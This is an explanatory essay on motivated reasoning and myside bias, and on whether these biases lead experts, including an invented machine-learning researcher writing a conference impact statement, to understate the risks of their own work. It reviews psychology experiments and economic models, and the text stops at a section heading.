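# Motivated reasoning and myside bias in experts' judgements of the risks of their own work

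## The claim and what it assumes

Motivated reasoning occurs when wanting a particular conclusion affects how a person seeks, judges or remembers evidence. Myside bias is the tendency to weigh evidence, produce arguments or test hypotheses in ways that favour one's existing opinions. Several writers on science and technology have argued that these biases lead experts to give too little weight to the risks of their own work. The claim matters because whoever builds a new drug, virus or AI system usually understands it best and is often the first person asked what could go wrong.

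Suppose a machine-learning researcher has spent three years on a method that lets a language model copy anyone's writing style from a handful of emails. Her paper is finished except for one paragraph, in which she must say how the method could do harm. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) required such a passage, called an impact statement, in papers for its 2026 meeting. If the consequences were familiar ones for the field, authors could copy a supplied sentence saying that the work has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". She could paste that in, or she could write about fraud and impersonation, estimate how likely they are, and perhaps decide to keep the code private. Her next job depends on the paper, and for three years she has been telling colleagues that the method will help people who struggle to write.

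According to the claim, her paragraph will probably come out too rosy even if she is honest and tries hard. As an argument it runs like this:

1. Wishes and prior opinions can distort judgement.
2. Experts are not exempt.
3. Authors have a stake in a favourable verdict on their work.
4. Estimates of future harm leave room for distortion, because feedback comes late and evidence is thin.
5. The distortion usually runs towards too little risk.
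6. So authors' own accounts of the harm their work could do understate the risk.

Versions of this argument appear in several fields. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, argued that scientists at US government agencies are "prone to misjudging how risky their activities really are". *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) makes the argument about AI developers and calls their conflict of interest "unquestionable". It has also been made about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, near Geneva, which some critics feared might create a dangerous black hole. When CERN's management set up a group to assess the collider's safety in 2007, all five members came from CERN's own theory division, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). *The Black Hole Case* (2009) points out that there would be an enormous scandal if a drug firm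 took a drug to market on the word of five of its own employees.

One reply is that physicists live on Earth too, so they have as much to lose as anyone. *The Black Hole Case* answers that the dispute is about small chances, such as one in 100,000, and that physicists might tolerate a higher chance of catastrophe from their experiments than the rest of humanity would. The reply is even weaker for the researcher with the writing-style method, since the victims of any fraud will mostly be strangers.

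Experts can have a stake in their work even when no money is involved. *Scientific Utopia* (2012) describes a conflict of interest in ordinary academic life, where scientists need publications to succeed but what gets published is not always true. It also argues that motivated reasoning has the most influence when the situation is complex, the information is ambiguous and there are legitimate reasons for more than one course of action. Estimates of future harm fit that description well. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but a researcher whose method could be used for fraud may wait years for the first case, and may never find out whether the fraudster used her method or someone else's.

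### Four ways to underweight a risk

"Underweight" can mean several things, and a definition from engineering helps to separate them. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) treats a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Each line of the answer gives a scenario, its probability and its consequence. An author can misjudge any of the three, or judge them all correctly and then disregard them.

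| What goes wrong | In the researcher's case | What to measure it against |
|---|---|---|
| Probability too low | She puts the chance of large-scale fraud at 1% when the evidence supports 10% | How often similar tools have led to fraud, or the estimate of an informed person with no stake |
| Severity too low | She expects embarrassing hoaxes, and people lose their savings | Damage in comparable incidents |
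| Harm left out | Forged evidence in court never occurs to her | Lists by outside assessors, and later records of incidents |
| Harm admitted, then ignored | She calls fraud likely and serious, and releases the code without a safeguard | What her own estimates imply, given the alternatives open to her |

Omissions are the hardest of these to catch, because an author cannot check a scenario she has not thought of. Conferences can help a little by giving authors prompts. The 2026 handbook of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, names eight areas of concern, including security, surveillance and deception. But every list is finite, as Kaplan and Garrick conceded, so they proposed an extra category, "other", with its own probability. If nothing in that category has happened yet, that is evidence that its probability is low, but it is weak evidence when the method is only three months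 old.

Johnson describes a case in which people stated a risk and then accepted it. In 2000 a US government laboratory started up the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. One risk model gave an upper limit of one in 10,000 for the chance that the machine would create a particle of "strange matter", which could in theory destroy the Earth. The safety report said that this left "a comfortable margin of error". A second version of the report gave the limit as one in 100,000. US regulators, by contrast, often act against private firms over a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. Although the limit was not a best guess, Johnson calculates that, taken at face value, a one-in-10,000 risk of losing everyone equates to more than 700,000 certain deaths.

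However, going ahead despite a risk is not necessarily a mistake. Kaplan and Garrick argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation, and that people accept risks only for the benefits that come with them. The researcher might reasonably publish despite a 10% chance of serious fraud if the method does enough good. She underweights the risk if she omits an easy safeguard that would preserve the benefit.

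### Why the true risk is seldom known

Usually nobody knows the true risk, so we can't simply compare her estimate with it. Nobody can release the method a thousand times and count the frauds. Past cases help, but someone has to decide which ones are similar. Her work is a machine-learning paper, a text generator and an impersonation tool, and each category may have a different record of harm. Statisticians call this the reference class problem, and Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, point out that it leaves no unique answer for an individual case.

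*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* observes that when a calculated probability is very small, the chance of an error in the calculation can be far larger. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that it is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the calculation is flawed.

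Kaplan and Garrick doubt that "absolute risk" means much. They give the example of a man in Los Angeles who didn't know there was a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching in was perfectly safe, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. They argue that what we call an absolute risk is always somebody else's perceived risk. But they also hold that two rational people with identical evidence must reach the same assessment. This suggests a workable standard, which is the estimate that an equally well-informed person with no stake in the work would give. Such people can be hard to find. CERN, for example, says that half the world's particle physicists come there for their research.

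### Priors, evidence and Bayes' rule

Even with an outside assessor to hand, a gap between two estimates does not show that either person is biased. An estimate combines what someone believed beforehand with what they made of the evidence, and Bayes' rule keeps the two apart. The prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. With probabilities written as odds, the rule is a single multiplication:

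odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose the claim is that criminals will use the writing-style method for large-scale fraud within five years. The researcher starts at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. Then a colleague spends an afternoon with the method and produces emails that fool half the department. Suppose this result has a probability of 60% if the claim is true and 20% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 9 and her estimate should rise to 25%.

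Now suppose she doesn't want to believe the result. She decides that the test was contrived and that her colleagues are gullible, so she treats the result as if the ratio were 1.5 and ends up at 14%. A second researcher, who started at about 5% and gave the test its full weight, also ends up at 14%. A reader who sees only the final figure cannot tell which of them discounted the evidence because it was unwelcome and which started with a lower prior, perhaps for good reasons.

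Small discounts also add up. Three independent tests, each with a ratio of 3, should take the first researcher from 10% to 75%. If she treats each ratio as 1.5, she reaches only 27%, even though she never ignored a result or moved in the wrong direction.

### Error, bias and honesty

An estimate can also be too low by chance. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, defines bias as a systematic error, meaning that repeating the same study many times would still give the wrong answer on average. Random error scatters the answers without shifting their average. For example, a hundred authors might estimate the risk of a method whose true risk is 10%. If their estimates range from 2% to 30% and average 10%, the group is noisy but unbiased, and the author who said 2% was too low by chance. The group would be biased if its estimates clustered tightly around 5%. The claim about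 experts is therefore about averages, and a single paragraph that understates a risk can't confirm it.

Hahn and Harris set a demanding standard for calling a deviation a bias. It must hold on average and across a broad range of cases, and it must reduce accuracy. They also explain how noise could mask a downward bias. Probabilities cannot fall below zero, so random error in judging a very small one has more room to push the estimate up than down. As a group, honest authors whose estimates are noisy would therefore tend to overstate tiny risks.

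A more biased judge can still be the more accurate one. The average squared error of an estimate equals its bias squared plus its variance, which is the square of its typical scatter. Suppose that, for the 10% risk, an outsider's estimates average 10% with a typical scatter of 8 percentage points, while an insider's average 7% with a scatter of 4. The outsider's average squared error is 64 and the insider's is 25 (9 from bias plus 16 from scatter). The insider underestimates the risk but is more accurate overall because she knows the work. Anyone who proposes to replace authors with outside assessors has to weigh the reduction in bias against the increase in scatter.

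The points above are about what an author believes, but the argument's conclusion is about what she writes. Hahn and Harris treat the evidence, the internal estimate and the report of that estimate as separate stages, and something can go wrong at any of them. A researcher who believes that fraud is likely might paste in the ready-made sentence to avoid trouble with reviewers, in which case her statement is misleading even though her judgement is sound. If she has instead talked herself into thinking that fraud is improbable, she is wrong but writes the sentence sincerely. The sentence fits both cases because in it the authors say only what they feel they must highlight.

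Whether researchers hide risks or sincerely see none matters for the choice of remedy. The 2026 reviewing guidelines for one NeurIPS track advised reviewers to reward authors, rather than punish them, for being up front about possible negative impact. That gives authors who are holding something back a reason to disclose it, but it does much less for those who sincerely see nothing to report, and the claim is mainly about them. May writes in *Bias in Science* that researchers' values can sway how they assess and describe evidence, sometimes deliberately and sometimes unconsciously. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) likewise warns that financial interests influence researchers who firmly believe in their own integrity.

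### Which premises are in dispute

Few people would dispute the premises about stakes and feedback in general terms. Jobs, grants and shares are documented. How late the feedback comes depends on the field. For example, a drug's common side effects show up far sooner than the misuse of a published method. The other three premises are more contested empirical claims about how people think.

Some scholars question even the premise that wishes distort judgement. Hahn and Harris contend that most research on motivated reasoning has not established a systematic departure from accuracy, let alone irrationality. The legal scholar Dan Kahan, in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, warns against arguing in a circle by claiming that someone believes a thing because it is useful to them, when the only evidence for this is that the belief is useful. To avoid this, a critic of the researcher would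 have to show how her wish affected her judgement, for example by showing that she searched for flaws in the unwelcome test but readily accepted a welcome one of the same quality. Whether expertise protects against this bias or just gives people better excuses for it is a separate empirical question.

The premise about the direction of the bias is the most disputed, and the conclusion depends on it. Different stakes can push risk estimates in different directions. A researcher who wants attention may gain from describing her method as dangerously powerful, and one who studies safety has a professional interest in there being something to worry about. Fear of blame can also raise estimates, because an author who would suffer far more for missing a disaster than for raising a false alarm has reason to err on the high side.

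## Motivated reasoning: how a wish can shape a conclusion

In the 1970s psychologists argued about whether wishes distort judgement at all. Critics of the early experiments said they could explain all the results without mentioning wishes. For example, a student who blames the examiner for a bad mark may have had good reason to expect a better one. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) answered the critics by describing the steps that might lead from a wish to a belief, and researchers still start from that account.

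On this account, people's goals influence which memories, beliefs and rules of inference they use when thinking about a problem. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the correct answer, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer. A person can have both goals at once. The researcher who has to describe the harms of her writing-style method may sincerely want her paragraph to be right and also want it to be reassuring.

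Kunda argues that people with a directional goal try to build a case for the conclusion they want that "would persuade a dispassionate observer", and that they accept the conclusion only if they find enough support for it. They feel objective because they don't notice that they are using only part of what they know, or that they could have argued the opposite if they had wanted to.

Several experiments fit this limit. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people tell someone that a boring task was great fun. Afterwards these people rated the task at 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, well short of great fun, compared with −0.45 for people who had told no such story. In a 1988 study by Omoto and Borgida, white men who expected to date a white woman liked her no better than men who expected only a brief meeting. In earlier experiments people did like an expected date more, but they knew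 much more about the person. These men knew little beyond her tastes in things like food and colour, which apparently wasn't enough to form a favourable impression.

The limit constrains the researcher little, because after three years with the method she has plenty of material for a reassuring case.

Wanting to be right can reduce bias, though not reliably. Kunda describes experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgements were less prone to several biases, but only if they were told before seeing the evidence. Kunda also suspected that when people want a particular answer, trying to be accurate could make them more biased, because thinking harder gives them more ways to justify that answer. Nobody had seriously tested this by 1990. More recently, *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reported that incentives and reminders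 to be accurate can reduce motivated reasoning, at least to some degree.

### Where a wish can act

A wish can affect a person's reasoning at several points between the question and the answer.

| Point in the reasoning | What the wish can change | In the researcher's case |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Whether she asks if she *can* believe a claim or if she *must* | She asks whether anything would allow her to call fraud unlikely |
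| The search | Where she looks, and what comes to mind | She thinks of people whom writing tools have helped |
| The standard of evidence | How many faults she finds | She calls her colleague's test contrived |
| The stopping point | When she has seen enough | She stops reading after one reassuring survey |
| Memory | What she recalls of past evidence and estimates | She remembers always having thought the risk was small |

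Thomas Gilovich, a psychologist at Cornell University, proposed that people ask "Can I believe this?" of a claim they like and "Must I believe this?" of one they dislike. They can nearly always find some evidence for the claim they like and a flaw in the one they dislike. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan tested this idea in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* by giving 44 students a logic puzzle that only about a fifth of people usually solve.

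The students filled in a questionnaire that classified their emotions as steady or changeable. They then had to test a rule, for example that everyone with steady emotions in a group of monks and rabbis had died early. Each of four cards described one man, with his emotional type on one side and whether he died early or late on the other. The visible sides showed "steady", "changeable", "early death" and "late death", and the students could turn over two cards. The right choice is "steady" and "late death", because only a steady man who died late could disprove the rule. Most people overlook the late-death card. The rule linked some students' own emotional type to an early death, and 46% of them chose correctly, compared with 10% of the other students.

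With only 44 students, the exact size of the gap is uncertain. But the students who disliked the rule reasoned better than the rest, so a wish can make people think well, but only about unwelcome claims. By the same logic, someone who hopes the writing-style method is dangerous will be quicker than its author to look for a case that disproves "this is safe".

A wish may also influence which statistical rule a person applies. In a well-known puzzle, a witness says that the taxi in a hit-and-run accident was green, and the reader learns what share of the city's taxis are green. Most people ignore that share. Ginossar and Trope (1987) asked some participants to answer as though they were the lawyer for the green taxi company. These participants used the share, and they gave much lower estimates of the chance that the taxi was green when green taxis were rare. Kunda notes that they may just have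 thought harder, rather than looked for a convenient rule. Someone estimating a risk has similar freedom when deciding which past technologies to count as comparable.

People often search their memory for evidence first. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong (1990) led some students to believe that introverts do better in life and others that extraverts do. The first group recalled more times when they had behaved like introverts, and recalled them faster. Wishes can also affect what people choose to read. Hutmacher and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people on average preferred information that suited them, and a 2024 study that found the same tendency in clinical psychologists making diagnoses. However, people sometimes seek out opposing information to rebut it, so an author who has read all her critics may still be biased.

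Kunda's best-known experiment, from 1987, concerns the standard of evidence people apply. Men and women read an article saying that caffeine was risky for women. According to McKenna (2024), in *Self-Awareness Processes in Motivated Reasoning*, the article linked caffeine to fibrocystic disease, which involves painful lumps in the breast. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Consumption made no such difference among men, or among women when the article described the risk as minor.

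The comparison with men helps rule out the possibility that heavy coffee drinkers doubted the article only because they had picked up reassuring facts about coffee. If that were the reason, the heavy drinkers among the men should have doubted it too. The control is imperfect because the women chose how much coffee they drank, and heavy drinkers may have differed from light ones in other ways.

Sherman and Kunda (1989) looked more closely at how readers discount unwelcome evidence. Their participants read a detailed description of a study in which caffeine either helped or hindered the progress of a serious disease. Readers with a reason to dislike the result listed fewer strengths in the study and rated its methods less sound. They could still tell its stronger features from its weaker ones, but they rated all of them a little lower, much as the researcher did with her colleague's test.

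In a 1992 experiment, Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied when people stop looking for evidence. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes how the researchers told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some believed that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that green meant they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People for whom an unchanged strip was bad news waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to test themselves again.

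Their extra care was reasonable in itself, since a healthy young person has grounds to doubt a surprising diagnosis. But applying such care to only one kind of result biases the conclusion. Suppose a researcher reruns every test that indicates her method is dangerous, but none that indicate it is safe. She will correct the false alarms but keep the false reassurances, so her final estimate of the risk will be too low even if she carries out each test perfectly.

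Finally, a wish may change what an estimate means to the person who makes it. Arrowood and Ross (1966) led some students to expect hard preparation for a test that they might not have to take. On a six-point scale, these students rated themselves as more likely to be called for the test than students who expected little preparation did. But the two groups agreed when they gave a percentage for people in their position generally. Kunda suggests that the wish had changed how students interpreted the percentage. An author could likewise make an accurate estimate of 10% and call it "unlikely" or "a serious possibility", depending on what she wants it to mean.

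### A café voucher and the risk of infection

Few of these experiments asked people to judge a risk they were about to take. *Motivated Risk Assessments* (Islam, 2021), a working paper from Lund University, reports one that did. It took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when visiting a café was pleasant but could lead to infection. Each of the 434 participants received a café voucher worth either €10 (the treatment group) or €1.50 (the control group), assigned at random. Islam followed the participants over time and measured how risky they thought a visit was, using questions both with and without a financial incentive.

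People with the larger voucher went to cafés more often. They also lowered their risk assessments relative to the control group, and they did so before the visit, so they could not have been learning from going and staying healthy. A voucher contains no information about a virus, so someone who updates only on evidence should not feel safer for having received one. Islam also checked whether the treated participants had gone at quieter times or looked up more information, and found support for neither explanation.

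The treated participants also remembered their earlier assessments as lower than they had been, compared with the control group. A mistake like this makes the bias hard to notice in oneself. Suppose someone puts a risk at 10%, later wants it to be lower, and comes to remember the original figure as 6%. A new estimate of 5% then seems like a minor adjustment, although it is half her first estimate.

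Islam's experiment is the closest match in this section to the claim about experts, because it randomly varied a stake and measured a risk estimate. A difference of €8.50 was enough to affect the estimates. However, the participants were judging a leisure activity rather than something they had built.

### Choosing what to believe about a dangerous job

The people with large vouchers stood to gain from a lower estimate, since they could enjoy their coffee without worrying. The economists George Akerlof and William Dickens had already modelled this kind of trade-off mathematically in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982). They assumed that people care about what they believe as well as what happens to them, that people have some control over their beliefs, for example through their choice of information, and that beliefs tend to persist.

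Their main example is a worker in a hazardous job. At first no safety equipment exists, so believing that the job is dangerous makes the worker afraid without making him any safer. Later, equipment goes on sale and he must decide whether to buy it. Persuading himself that the job is safe spares him fear early on, but it later leads him to make the worse decision of not buying the equipment.

As an invented example, suppose an accident would cost him $100,000 and its true probability is 5% in each period, for an average loss of $5,000 per period. The equipment removes the danger. Fear costs him $1,000 per period if he believes the true figure, and this cost falls in proportion to his belief, so at 2.5% it is $500. When the equipment becomes available, he buys it if the price is no more than his expected accident loss plus the cost of his fear. For a believed probability *b*, that sum is $100,000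 × *b* plus $20,000 × *b*, or $120,000 × *b*. He will therefore pay $3,000 if he believes the risk is at least 2.5%, and $4,800 if he believes it is at least 4%.

The table gives his average total cost over both periods. It leaves out the $5,000 accident loss in the first period, which he can't avoid whatever he believes.

| What he believes | Equipment costs $3,000 | Equipment costs $4,800 |
|---|---|---|
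| The truth (5%) | $1,000 fear + $3,000 = $4,000 | $1,000 fear + $4,800 = $5,800 |
| Just enough to buy | At 2.5%: $500 fear + $3,000 = $3,500 | At 4%: $800 fear + $4,800 = $5,600 |
| No danger at all | $5,000 in accident losses | $5,000 in accident losses |

The equipment is worth buying at either price because it prevents an average loss of $5,000. But at both prices the worker does best to underestimate the danger. If the equipment costs $3,000, he does best to halve his estimate, which still leaves him worried enough to buy it. If it costs $4,800, he does best to deny the danger altogether and go without.

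Let *p* be the true probability of an accident, *L* the loss from an accident, *S* the price of the equipment and *F* the cost of fear at the true belief. He buys the equipment only if he puts the probability at *S* ÷ (*L* + *F*/*p*) or higher. Complete denial leaves him better off when the fear that comes with the lowest belief at which he would buy costs more than the equipment would save him, which is *pL* − *S*. In the $4,800 case, he would have to put up with $800 of fear to save $200. If no equipment were ever going to arrive, denial would always leave him better off, because an accurate belief would never help him.

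Akerlof and Dickens concluded that safety laws can make such workers better off. If the law requires the equipment, the worker can feel perfectly safe in the first period and still have protection in the second. His cost is then only the price of the equipment, $3,000 or $4,800, which is the lowest figure in its column.

In the model, the worker can choose any belief about the risk, even zero, which conflicts with Kunda's view that people need a plausible case for what they believe. Suppose the lowest figure he could defend to himself were 1%. If the equipment cost $4,800, going without it would mean $200 of fear in each of the two periods and $5,000 in accident losses. That total of $5,400 is less than the $5,600 total if he bought the equipment, so he would go without. But if the evidence ruled out anything below 1.5%, denial would no longer leave him better off. Good evidence can therefore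 improve his decision even if he still underestimates the risk.

### When strangers bear the harm

The worker has a strong reason not to deceive himself too much, because any accident would happen to him. He may still underestimate the danger, and so may physicists who share the risk of their own experiments.

The researcher with the writing-style method lacks even this restraint. Suppose a safeguard would cost her $3,000 and prevent $5,000 of expected fraud. Before release she feels guilt rather than fear, and at the true belief this guilt costs her the equivalent of $4,000 per period. If the losses were her own, she would be best off believing the risk was a third of its true size. She would then bear $1,333 of guilt and buy the safeguard, for a total of $4,333, whereas denial would cost her $5,000. But if strangers bear the losses and she can expect only $500 of damage to her career, denial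 costs her only that $500. Any belief strong enough to make her buy the safeguard would cost her at least $5,667, including the price of the safeguard.

In this extension of the model, a researcher who felt no guilt would have no reason to deceive herself. She would admit the harm and ignore it. The greatest distortion would come from people who care enough about the victims to feel bad but won't suffer the damage themselves. This is only a prediction, and different assumptions would weaken it. For example, the researcher would bear more of the losses if she were legally liable, if there were a good chance of someone tracing a fraud back to her method, or if she would feel remorse when a fraud happened.

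### Bias that people approve of

According to Kunda, people keep up an appearance of objectivity even to themselves, which suggests they would drop a bias if they noticed it. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, found an exception. They asked 347 people about claims such as "God exists" and "people have free will". For each claim, participants said how far their evidence supported it, whether they believed it, and whether believing it would make them, for example, a better friend or more useful to society.

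When people said that their evidence did not favour a claim, they still believed it only 17% of the time. But for the fifth of beliefs that they rated as most morally valuable, the figure was 43%, and they generally felt justified. Practical benefits, such as an easier life or being more popular, predicted little once the analysis included moral value.

Those results are correlations, so Cusimano and Lombrozo then ran an experiment with 1,070 people. Each participant read about one of two real studies of restaurant tipping in Houston, which used very similar methods. One found that white customers left larger tips than ethnic-minority customers, and the other found no difference. Some participants learned only the methods and aims, while others also learned the results.

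Knowing the result hardly changed how people rated the quality of the study that found no difference (3.65 out of 7, against 3.63). People rated the study that found a difference lower when they knew its result (3.49, against 3.84 among those who didn't). Prior expectations don't easily explain this, because people in a pilot survey had on average guessed that there was a difference.

Participants then rated how much their views on racial respect had influenced them. Among people who read about the study that found a difference, the average was 4.24 out of 7 for those who knew the result and 3.59 for those who didn't. Across all conditions, 74% said these views had influenced them by the right amount. Quality ratings fell modestly, by about a third of a point, but reported influence rose in the same condition, so participants seem to have had some insight into what they were doing.

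The researcher might react similarly. She may feel that doubting the project would be disloyal to her colleagues or to the struggling writers she wants to help. If so, telling her she is biased may achieve little, because she may agree and see nothing wrong with it. She would probably be less willing to defend a belief on the grounds that it helped her career. Moral motives can also raise a risk estimate. A researcher who thinks it reckless to call any new tool safe will demand more evidence before doing so.

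In other settings, people seem less aware of their bias. Across McKenna's six studies, people often under-reported how much their wishes influenced them. In a simulated count of political ballots, they generally reported less bias than their peers saw in them, although the most biased did report more. These results may differ from Cusimano and Lombrozo's because people see respect as a legitimate reason to be strict with a study, but don't see party loyalty as a legitimate reason to reject a ballot.

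### Which wishes matter, and which findings have held up

Kunda's definition of motivation covers any wish about the outcome of reasoning, but other psychologists think a wish matters mainly when it concerns a person's self-image. *A New Look at Motivated Inference* (Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman, 1995) reports three studies in which people tended to put forward flattering theories of success only when their self-esteem was under pressure. Hutmacher and colleagues think relevance to identity is the most promising general explanation, but they add that similar biases appear in simple learning tasks that have nothing to do with identity.

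Which experts one should worry about depends on which motive matters most. If identity matters most, a researcher who has spent three years telling colleagues that her method will help people has a stronger motive than a contractor who earned the same money for a month's work on it. Psychologists can't yet say which motive operates in which situation, so a critic can't infer how biased an expert is from the expert's salary.

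Measuring the bias is difficult too. Many experiments ask people to rate an argument or a study on a scale that has no correct answer. If supporters of a policy give a study 5 out of 7 and opponents give it 3, the gap doesn't show which group is wrong, or by how much. The gap may also come from different prior beliefs. Celniker and Ditto (2024) measured prior beliefs and wishes separately and found that each contributed.

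Even so, the central finding has held up well. Hutmacher and colleagues report that people judge evidence more favourably when it suits them, and that this holds across many topics, designs and measures, in recent studies as well as old ones. On average, people also prefer agreeable information, though the preference varies a lot between studies. A meta-analysis found only a small effect for selective memory, and a 2022 study suggests that it often plays no prominent role, so Islam's result about misremembered risk assessments needs repeating. Researchers still dispute whether people revise their beliefs more after good news than after bad, because some of the evidence may be a statistical artefact.

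Experiments in the tradition of Festinger and Carlsmith have replicated less well. In 2024 Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues published a replication of a later experiment of this type, with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. People who wrote an essay against their own opinion ended up closer to the essay's position than people who wrote a neutral one, but whether they had felt free to refuse made no significant difference. Kunda's 1990 case for motivated reasoning had relied partly on free choice making a difference, because that suggested people changed their minds to avoid feeling foolish. That part of the case is now much weaker.

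## Myside bias, and whether intelligence or training reduces it

Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence more favourably when it supports what one already believes. It can lead an expert to misjudge a risk even when she doesn't want any particular answer. If she already thinks a method is safe, she may be less critical of evidence that it is safe than of evidence that it is dangerous.

Two hypothetical colleagues of the researcher with the writing-style method show how myside bias differs from motivated reasoning. Anna works in another department and has believed for years that text tools do little harm. She gains nothing from the project, and nobody will praise or blame her for what she says about it. Ben joined the project last week and will lose his job if the paper fails, but he has never thought about fraud and has no idea how likely it is. When they hear about the emails that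 fooled half the department, both call the test contrived. Anna shows myside bias because she dismisses the test to fit what she already believes, while Ben shows motivated reasoning because he dismisses it out of a wish for the paper to succeed.

Few real people have only an opinion or only a stake. Most people like to have been right, so Anna has at least a small stake in her old opinion. Once Ben has talked himself into thinking that fraud is unlikely, he has an opinion too, and he will read the next piece of evidence much as Anna would. The researcher has had both an opinion and a stake for three years, so nobody watching her could tell which was influencing her judgement.

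The difference affects how to improve an estimate. Guaranteeing Ben's job would remove his motive, but no such guarantee would help with Anna. An outside assessor has no stake in the work but may have held a firm view of it for years. If the assessor already believes the method is dangerous, myside bias will push the risk estimate up. Myside bias therefore leads to low estimates only among people who already think the work is safe.

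Confirmation bias is any tendency to seek or favour evidence that fits a hypothesis, whether or not the person believes it. Myside bias is the narrower case in which the hypothesis is the person's own opinion. If a supervisor tells a student to check whether a method will lead to fraud, and the student looks only for cases of fraud, the student shows confirmation bias even without having an opinion or caring about the answer.

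### How psychologists measure it

One way to measure myside bias is to ask people for arguments on both sides of an issue. In a 2003 study, Maggie Toplak and Keith Stanovich asked participants for their opinions on propositions, for example that university students should pay the full cost of their education, and had them write arguments for and against each one. Participants wrote more arguments for their own side than for the other.

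Researchers also measure myside bias by asking people to criticise flawed experiments. Paul Klaczynski and colleagues made up such experiments and varied whether the conclusion agreed with the reader's opinion. Readers were harsher on experiments whose conclusions they disagreed with.

Some of that harshness could be reasonable. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a method is dangerous, and an 80% chance that a study of it is sound. A sound study always gives the right answer, and a faulty one is no better than a coin toss. The study could report danger because it is sound and the method is dangerous (80% × 10% = 8%), or because it is faulty and reports danger by chance (20% × 50% = 10%). If it does report danger, the chance that it is sound is therefore 8 in 18, or 44%. If it reports safety, the same calculation gives 72 in 82, or 88%. A fair reader would therefore be about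 twice as confident that the study was sound if it reported safety than if it reported danger.

This excuse works best for a reader who sees only the result. Klaczynski's participants could read how each experiment worked, and each experiment's faults were the same whatever its result, so anyone who noticed a fault only when they disliked the conclusion would have missed the same fault when they liked it.

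Stanovich and Richard West asked participants to rate other people's arguments about abortion and the legal drinking age. Experts had judged the arguments to be about equally good, but participants rated those for their own side higher. They also preferred one-sided arguments to balanced ones, whichever side the argument took.

The tests closest to the claim about experts concern people's own habits. Stanovich and West found that smokers were less likely than non-smokers to acknowledge the health effects of second-hand smoke, and that people who drank more were less likely to acknowledge the health risks of alcohol. The second-hand smoke question is especially relevant because it concerns harm that people's own behaviour does to others. But a smoker has a stake as well as an opinion, so the result can't separate Anna's problem from Ben's. It is also only a correlation, and people who doubt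 the danger may be more willing to smoke.

In another of their experiments, each participant read about a car that was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. Some read that the car was German and that the United States was considering a ban, while others read that it was the Ford Explorer and that Germany was considering a ban. Both versions used the Ford's real figures. Support for a ban was 78.4% for the German car and 51.4% for the Ford.

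No participant saw both versions, so nothing reminded them to be consistent. This makes the experiment closer to ordinary life, where a researcher judges her own method without having to judge an identical one from a rival laboratory. However, familiarity may explain part of the gap, because one version named a well-known model and the other said only "a particular German car".

### Why intelligence makes so little difference

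In the 1980s, David Perkins and colleagues found that more intelligent people came up with more arguments in total, but intelligence had much less to do with how many arguments they found against their own position. An intelligent author's paragraph may therefore look more thorough than other people's without being much more balanced.

In later studies too, people with greater cognitive ability showed no less myside bias. In Toplak and Stanovich's experiment, the size of the bias did not correlate with cognitive ability. Klaczynski's participants with better verbal ability gave better criticisms of both conclusions they liked and conclusions they disliked, but the gap in quality between the two was just as large. Stanovich and West compared students of higher and lower ability on 15 issues where they had found myside bias, and the more able group was no less biased on any of them. More able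 participants were no less biased about the dangerous car either.

Intelligence does help with a different task, in which people are told to treat an argument's premises as true and judge only its logic. One such argument is that all things that are smoked are good for the health, cigarettes are smoked, and so cigarettes are good for the health. The conclusion is false, but it follows from the premises. People often call such an argument invalid because they don't believe its conclusion, but more intelligent people make this mistake less often when given these instructions.

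The likely reason is that setting an opinion aside takes mental effort, and intelligent people are better at it once they know they have to. Participants in the experiments on myside bias weren't told to, and a request to "write down arguments for and against" doesn't make it clear that their own opinion might get in the way. The researcher is in the same position when her conference asks for a paragraph about harm. Her intelligence would be more useful if she were first prompted to set aside her opinion of the method.

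Most of the participants in these studies were university students, whose intelligence varies less than that of the whole population, and this narrower range makes any correlation with intelligence look smaller. If the true correlation were 0.30 and students' scores were spread only 70% as widely as the whole population's, the correlation among students would be about 0.21. Several of the studies found a correlation of zero, which is smaller than the narrower range alone would produce.

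Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, tested a wider range of adults, 404 Canadians and Americans, online for six biases. People with higher cognitive ability were less prone to three of them, including the tendency to judge logic by whether the conclusion is believable. But ability made no detectable difference to self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for successes and blame failures on something else. Of the six, self-serving bias is probably the closest to how an author views her own work, though it isn't quite myside bias.

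### Does training help people find their own mistakes?

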